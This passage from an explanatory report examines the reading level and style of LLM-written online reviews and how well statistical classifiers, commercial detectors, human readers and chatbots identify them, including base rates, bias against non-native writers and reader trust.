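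If the preference is real, training could greatly amplify it. The penalty β in the earlier formula for preference training is commonly 0.1 in DPO. At that value, training on a preference of 52.4 to 47.6 would multiply the favored abstract's likelihood relative to the other by 2.6.

"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit this explanation. People chose the version with more favored words only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" now does. They noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. The two Llama models also differ in supervised fine-tuning, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of preference training.

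Juzek and Ward think raters like such words because people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. This is compatible with the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, since a typical phrase can consist of long words.

But the best-known AI words explain little of the reading grade. The six words at the top of Juzek and Ward's list with the clearest increases ("nuanced", "nuance" as a verb, "firstly", "reliance", "generalizability" and "underscore") average nine letters. They make up about one word in 2,200 of the post-trained model's text, which adds less than a hundredth of a grade to its ARI. Most of the extra word length in GPT-4-Turbo's reviews must come from ordinary long words.

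### Requests for a different style

Part of the formality may come from the prompt. Gambetti and Han used a template from OpenAI's website that didn't mention Yelp or ask for a casual tone. The template also presented the elite user's text as information to use rather than a style to copy. As a result, GPT-4-Turbo may have written something closer to a newspaper critic's review, though nobody has tested this.

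Asking a model for a more human style can lower the reading grade of its reviews. Schäfer and colleagues sent one set of generated reviews back to the model to be humanized, and it scored lower on reading-grade formulas than the set without this step. The researchers don't state the size of the difference, and they compared only machine-written reviews, so the result doesn't show that the revised reviews matched customers' reviews. The instructions also asked for deliberate errors and shifts in vocabulary, which could have affected the scores.

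The antenna reviews printed by Xia and colleagues show why requesting a style can have mixed effects. Llama 70B wrote one review from a prompt containing only the product's name, a title and a rating, and another after receiving a customer's review as a style example. The scores below are calculated by hand from the printed texts.

| Antenna review | Letters per word | Words per sentence | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
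| Customer | 3.9 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama 70B, bare request | 4.6 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama 70B, with style example | 4.2 | 14.8 | 5.6 |

The style example brought the word length closer to the customer's, but it also made the sentences longer, so the grade didn't fall. One sentence runs two statements together without a period, as a hurried customer might. The bare request also produced "picking up stations that my old antenna couldn't", the kind of clause that GPT-4o overuses.

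Both Llama versions are far below the twelfth-grade level of GPT-4-Turbo's restaurant reviews. A single product can't establish an average, but these texts show that a post-trained model can write a plain review without being asked for plain language. The tweets in Alsadhan's study, where the models scored lower than people, also support this.

A model keeps some of its own style even when asked to write in another. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six LLMs wrote reviews imitating particular people. On a plot that places similar texts close together, each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster. Some models also varied their style more than others, so the same request for casual writing could lower the reading grade more for one model than for another.

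### Why the 2023 and 2024 grades disagree

Machine-written text scored slightly below human text in the 2023 Yelp study and far above it in the 2024 one. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute this change to the model alone. Gambetti and Han used the same prompt template both times, but in 2023 they measured live reviews that a classifier had flagged. If an LLM wrote some of those reviews, nobody knows which model or prompt was used.

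The available models changed between the two studies, and the amount of post-training may have changed with them. In 2022 OpenAI offered GPT-3 both as base models and as versions trained to follow instructions. A model with less post-training would probably have written less formally. The studies also used different temperatures, but a lower temperature could raise or lower the reading grade. It makes "accommodating" more likely relative to "chill", which raises the grade, but in another sentence it could favor "good" over "exquisite", which would lower it.

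The flagged reviews averaged only about 40 words, roughly a quarter of the length of GPT-4-Turbo's. A review that short has less room for elaborate sentences, and a missing period distorts its readability grade more. Its length also raises doubts about the classifier's labels. For a survey, Gambetti and Han matched elite reviews of 100 to 180 words with GPT-3 versions of similar length, so GPT-3 often wrote much longer reviews from their prompts than the ones the classifier flagged on Yelp.

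Classifier errors would shrink a real gap in reading grade, but they are unlikely to hide a five-grade gap. By the earlier estimate, a little over half of the flagged reviews were machine-written. If those averaged grade 12.2, as GPT-4-Turbo's reviews did, and the wrongly flagged ones averaged 7.05, as human reviews did, the whole group would average about 9.8. For the group to average its actual 6.82, the wrongly flagged reviews would have to average below first grade.

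So either people wrote nearly all the flagged reviews, or the machine-written ones were much plainer than GPT-4-Turbo's. They may have been plainer because an older model wrote them, because the prompt asked for casual language, or because a user edited the text before posting it. Gambetti and Han could narrow this down by scoring the 12,000 reviews that GPT-3 wrote for their 2023 collection, since their authorship and prompts are known.

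## How well these differences identify a machine-written review

GPT-4-Turbo's restaurant reviews had an average reading level more than five school grades above that of reviews by Yelp's elite users. But a moderator has to judge one review at a time, and many reviews fall where the two groups overlap. A review by an elite user who likes long sentences can score at grade 11, higher than a plain GPT-4-Turbo review at grade 10.

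The averages and standard deviations that Gambetti and Han published in 2024 allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. The table shows the cutoffs and error rates for a moderator who uses a single measure and sets the cutoff so that it misjudges the same share of each group. The calculations assume that scores follow a normal distribution (log-normal for perplexity).

| Measure | Cutoff | Share of each group misjudged |
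|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 68 | 10% |
| Gunning Fog | 10.4 | 13% |
| ARI | 10.1 | 14% |
| Difficult words | 29 | 25% |
| Words per sentence | 17.2 | 28% |
| Perplexity | 39 | 42% |

Perplexity is the measure people most often associate with AI detection, but it identifies machine-written reviews barely better than guessing, which would misjudge 50 percent of reviews. This is because the authentic reviews' scores spread widely above and below GPT-4-Turbo's narrow range.

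These reviews averaged around 150 words, but a typical Amazon review has 30, and averages based on fewer words vary more by chance. In the kettle review from earlier, the standard deviation of word length is about two letters. At that rate, the average word length of a 30-word text varies by about 0.37 letters by chance, and GPT-4-Turbo's words were only about 0.6 letters longer on average than the elite users'. A cutoff halfway between the two averages would misjudge one 30-word review in five, compared with one 150-word review in 28. The real error rates would be higher, since this calculation ignores differences between customers' writing styles.

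### Classifiers built on the measures

Combining the measures works much better than any one of them alone. Gambetti and Han trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, on their seven text measures. It labeled 95.46 percent of the test reviews correctly. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores, reached 94.99 percent. In a version that also used features of the attached photographs, Reading Ease, ARI and Fog were among the five most influential features, but perplexity was not.

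Classifiers that used the full text did better still. A fine-tuned GPT-Neo reached 99.68 percent, so the wording contains information that the seven measures miss. All of these results apply to one LLM, one prompt and one city.

Accuracy also depends on which LLM wrote the text. Shan and colleagues trained classifiers on 14 style measures, using articles, abstracts, Reddit answers and stories instead of reviews. Accuracy was between 92 and 99 percent for seven of the eight LLMs, but only 79 percent for GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test with newer commercial models, it was 82 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 79 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. These lower figures may be due to the size of the test rather than newer models being harder to identify, because accuracy for the older Llama 3.1 8B also fell from 98 percent in the main test to 81 percent in a similarly small one.

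### Base rates

When machine-written reviews are rare, even a detector with 95 percent accuracy can wrongly flag almost as many reviews as it correctly flags. About half of Gambetti and Han's test reviews came from GPT-4-Turbo, but the share on a real site may be far lower. Their random forest caught 95.2 percent of the machine-written reviews and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 4.3 percent of the authentic ones. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 reviews were machine-written, it would correctly flag 476 and wrongly flag 409, so about 54 percent of the flagged reviews would be machine-written.

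The next table shows the same calculation for other shares of machine-written reviews, and for a stricter detector that catches just as many of them but wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of authentic reviews.

| Machine-written share of all reviews | Correct flags, 4.3% false positives | Correct flags, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 66% |
| 5% | 54% | 91% |
| 20% | 85% | 98% |

Detectors also flag human-written reviews on live sites. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, a study of how readers rate AI-assisted reviews, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran the online detector ZeroGPT on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews from before ChatGPT's release, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. By July 2023 it was flagging about 2.3 percent. If its error rate stayed the same, people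 wrote about two-thirds of the reviews it flagged that month. For Amazon reviews of cameras and related products, the share rose from about 3 to 6 percent, so on the same assumption about half of the later flags would be wrong. Nearly a quarter of the Yelp reviews were too short for ZeroGPT to score.

### Transfer to other models and datasets

A detector can also fail on text unlike its training data. Gambetti and Han tested an older OpenAI detector on both of their collections. It labeled 77 percent of the reviews correctly in the 2023 test with GPT-3, but only 45 percent in the 2024 test with GPT-4-Turbo, which is worse than guessing. Its precision and recall in 2024 imply that it flagged about 12 percent of the authentic reviews and 3.5 percent of the machine-written ones.

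Schäfer and colleagues trained a detector on their Google reviews and tested it on the RAID collection of human and machine-written texts. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged over the human and machine-written groups. The detector scored 0.9998 on Google reviews held back from training, but 0.41 on RAID's film reviews, 0.36 on its news and 0.30 on its Reddit posts.

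On the Google reviews, the detector scored 1.0 for text by Claude, 0.4997 for text by Gemini and 0.5000 for human text. The scores near 0.50 can't mean that the detector labeled about half of the texts correctly, as Schäfer and colleagues interpret them, because a detector that got half of the human reviews wrong couldn't score 0.9998 overall.

The averaging probably explains these scores. A set of Gemini reviews contains no human text. If the detector labels even one of them as human, the calculation adds a human group with an F1 of zero, which is averaged with a nearly perfect machine score to give almost 0.5. If the detector makes no mistakes, there is no human group and the score is 1. For a single-source score *s* below 1, the share of correct labels is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), so 0.4997 means that the detector labeled 99.9 percent of the Gemini reviews correctly. Applied to the separate scores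 for Google reviews of 20 to 100 words, the formula gives an overall F1 of 0.9937, which matches the published figure.

Converting the RAID scores in the same way changes what they seem to show.

| Share flagged as machine-written | Film reviews | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (wrongly flagged) | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Llama, chat version | 99% | 95% | 86% |
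| Mistral, chat version | 99.8% | 75% | 55% |
| Mistral, base version | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| MPT, chat version | 91% | 63% | 51% |
| MPT, base version | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |

The detector caught nearly all the film reviews by most of the chat models but missed nearly all those by base models, which have had no post-training. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training produces much of the recognizable style of LLMs. Schäfer and colleagues trained the detector on reviews by the instruction-following version of Mistral, and the Mistral text it missed came mostly from the base version. This weakens their conclusion that subject matter affects detection more than the choice of LLM does, which they based partly on the detector missing Mistral's text. Subject matter still has an effect, since the detector caught fewer of the chat models' Reddit posts.

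The overall F1 of 0.41 therefore understates how well the detector caught chatbot reviews. Its more serious weakness is that it wrongly flagged 12 percent of human film reviews. Detectors trained on RAID wrongly flagged even more human text when Schäfer and colleagues tested them on Google reviews. By the same conversion, the detector trained on film reviews flagged 56 percent of the human-written Google reviews, the one trained on Reddit posts flagged 82 percent, and the one trained on news flagged all of them. A detector trained on all four kinds of text scored above 0.95 on each, so broader training data solved much of the problem, at least for those four.

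The near-perfect scores on Google reviews may partly reflect the prompts. One prompt told the LLMs to use phrases such as "It made me feel", which a detector could learn to recognize. Schäfer and colleagues raise a similar possibility. The detector also did well on reviews by three LLMs that it had not trained on, and on reviews of health apps, but these all came from the same set of prompts. Even among Google reviews of 20 to 100 words, it caught about 97 percent of those by Qwen, the hardest of the three LLMs to detect. A few giveaway phrases could make even a short review easy to identify, which average word length could not do.

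### Human readers

People are much worse than trained classifiers at identifying machine-written reviews. In 2023, Gambetti and Han showed 80 people pairs of reviews, one by an elite user and one by GPT-3, and asked which was machine-written. After 15 practice pairs, participants were right 57 percent of the time and chose "unsure" 11 percent of the time. Gambetti and Han don't specify whether unsure answers counted as errors. If they did, participants were right about 64 percent of the time when they made a choice. Participants did somewhat better when both reviews described the same restaurant (about 62 percent) than when they didn't (51 to 55 percent).

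For *The Turing test of online reviews*, Kovács (2024) had GPT-4 write reviews similar to 2019 Yelp reviews of the same restaurants, and asked people to judge reviews one at a time. Participants identified the source correctly only about half the time, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*. AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* reports that he offered a bonus for getting at least 16 of 20 right, and that six of 151 people earned it. Guessing would produce about one winner in a group that size, so a few participants probably had some skill.

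In his second experiment, participants rated reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They recognized human reviews about half the time and GPT-4's only about a third of the time. In *Genuine or Fake?*, Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025) found that 151 consumers were right in 53.2 percent of 906 judgments. The margin of error is at least 3 percentage points, so this result is also compatible with guessing.

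Meng and colleagues asked 288 British adults to judge whether the 25 Amazon reviews and 25 ChatGPT o1 reviews described earlier were real. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time. They called 65.8 percent of the real reviews real, but also 64.2 percent of the generated ones, so their answers barely depended on who wrote the review. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident participants were no more accurate.

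Participants responded consistently to one cue, the star rating. The higher it was, the more often they called a review fake, whether a person or a model had written it. The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.72 for the real reviews and 0.75 for the generated ones. This suspicion of praise did not help in this sample, where the real reviews had a higher average rating (4.4 stars) than the generated ones (3.9), though it makes sense on a site where sellers buy five-star reviews. The suspicion also made people more likely to believe machine-written complaints, which Fröhnel and colleagues found especially hard for consumers to detect.

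General-purpose chatbots did no better. Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven LLMs, whose accuracy ranged from 36 to 50 percent. Most called nearly every review real, and longer reviews were more likely to get that label. ChatGPT o1 recognized only about 1 percent of the reviews it had written, so being able to write in a certain style evidently doesn't enable a model to recognize that style when a user asks.

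### Commercial detectors

Programs built for detection can do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on RoBERTa. The test used 1,992 passages in six genres, including consumer and restaurant reviews, with machine-written text by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

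Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and only slightly more on short ones. It was the only detector that could keep false positives at or below 0.5 percent without missing much of the machine-written text. Its performance dropped little on passages under 50 words, the length of a typical customer review. OriginalityAI and GPTZero were less accurate overall, and Jabarian and Imas consider neither suitable for passages that short. They judge the RoBERTa detector unsuitable wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

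Pangram's near-zero error in this sample is weaker evidence of its accuracy on reviews alone. If the passages were evenly divided among the genres, 332 were restaurant reviews. Even if people had written all 332 and Pangram had flagged none, its true false positive rate for restaurant reviews could still be as high as 0.9 percent. Pangram's average scores for human and machine-written text were also closer together for restaurant reviews than for any other genre, though still far apart.

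The good results also depend on the detector and the year. Kovács's GPT-4 reviews fooled both people and automated detectors, according to Tech Newsday's *Tests unable to distinguish AI from human reviews* (2024). Detectors may have improved since then, but his prompts and choice of detectors could also explain the difference.

### False accusations of non-native writers

A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of these as machine-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, which is low for predictable text, and people with a limited English vocabulary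 tend to write more predictably.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) later built detectors from linguistic features and perplexity for essays from the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. They reported nearly perfect accuracy and, unlike Liang and colleagues, no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Such bias is therefore not inevitable, although detection is easier for a tool trained on one exam's essays than for a public tool that has to handle any text.

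Both studies used essays, so neither gives an error rate for reviews. The Yelp results suggest that a detector might treat non-native reviewers more fairly if it used readability as well as perplexity. GPT-4-Turbo's reviews combined predictable wording with long words and sentences, while a customer with limited English is more likely to use predictable wording and short words. A detector based on perplexity alone can't distinguish the two. Testing this would require reviews by people whose first language is known.

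### AI-edited reviews

Detectors face a different problem when a customer drafts a review and an LLM tidies it up. Shan and colleagues compared human texts with fully generated ones and with LLM-edited versions of human texts. They report the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table compares their 14 style measures with EditLens, a neural detector designed to estimate how heavily an LLM has edited a text.

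| Comparison | Style measures | EditLens (Llama version) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text and human text | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edited text and generated text | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Edited text and human text | 0.80 | 0.97 |

By the style measures, edited text is much closer to human writing than to generated text. Editing also doesn't always shift text toward the generated style. Generated texts spread their words more evenly than human texts do, repeating common words less, but editing made the spread slightly less even. A detector trained to recognize the style of generated text may therefore miss many edited texts.

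EditLens shows that editing still leaves traces in the wording. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human texts, it detected 91 percent of edited texts. Shan and colleagues didn't test reviews, and an editor can change little in a 30-word review.

Catching more LLM-edited reviews doesn't necessarily help a review site, since removing an honest one would penalize a real customer, who may have used the LLM because English is their second language.

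### How readers value these reviews

In 2023, Gambetti and Han suggested that machine-written reviews might hold readers' attention better than authentic ones because they were easier to read, and might therefore bias people's choice of restaurant. They based this on the 0.23-grade gap in the flagged Yelp reviews, but the gap reversed in their 2024 data.

Knight and colleagues found that reviews flagged by ZeroGPT after ChatGPT's release received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp, by about 0.17 standard deviations, and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by 0.14. The researchers adjusted for star rating, length and tone, but newer reviews have had less time to collect votes. To address this, they compared the same Yelp reviewers before and after the release. Reviewers whose share of flagged reviews rose still lost votes relative to others, but only if they lacked elite status.

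Many of the flagged reviews were probably written by people, so the lost votes may be a reaction to a style that readers associate with ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT's release, flagged reviews had no disadvantage on Yelp and got more helpful votes than others on Amazon.

In an experiment, Knight and colleagues showed 292 people Yelp reviews or ChatGPT's rewrites of them, and told them that either the customer or ChatGPT had written the review. When people believed that a customer was the author, they rated ChatGPT's text about as useful, helpful and authentic as the originals. The ChatGPT label lowered ratings for both kinds of text. On a seven-point scale, authenticity ratings fell by 1.6 points for ChatGPT's text and 2.5 points for the customers' own text.

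Suspicion that the experience was invented explains most of this penalty. In a second experiment, which used only human-written reviews, the ChatGPT label lowered helpfulness by 0.84 points when participants knew nothing more about the review, but by only 0.14 points when they read that it was based on a verified in-person experience. A label saying that the customer wrote the review and ChatGPT edited it lowered helpfulness by 0.64 points without verification and 0.34 with it. As planned in advance, the researchers excluded people in the verified groups who didn't believe the visit had happened, so verification would probably reassure a general audience less.

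Readers on a live site see no such labels and have to guess. In a third experiment, people read real Yelp reviews without being told who wrote them. They were only 7 percentage points more likely to think that AI had written most of a review if ZeroGPT had flagged it. They rated flagged reviews as slightly less authentic, by 0.18 points, but helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly. None of the experiments measured reading grade, so they don't directly test whether easier text attracts readers, but they suggest that any such advantage would be small compared with the loss of trust when readers suspect that a review didn't come from a customer.
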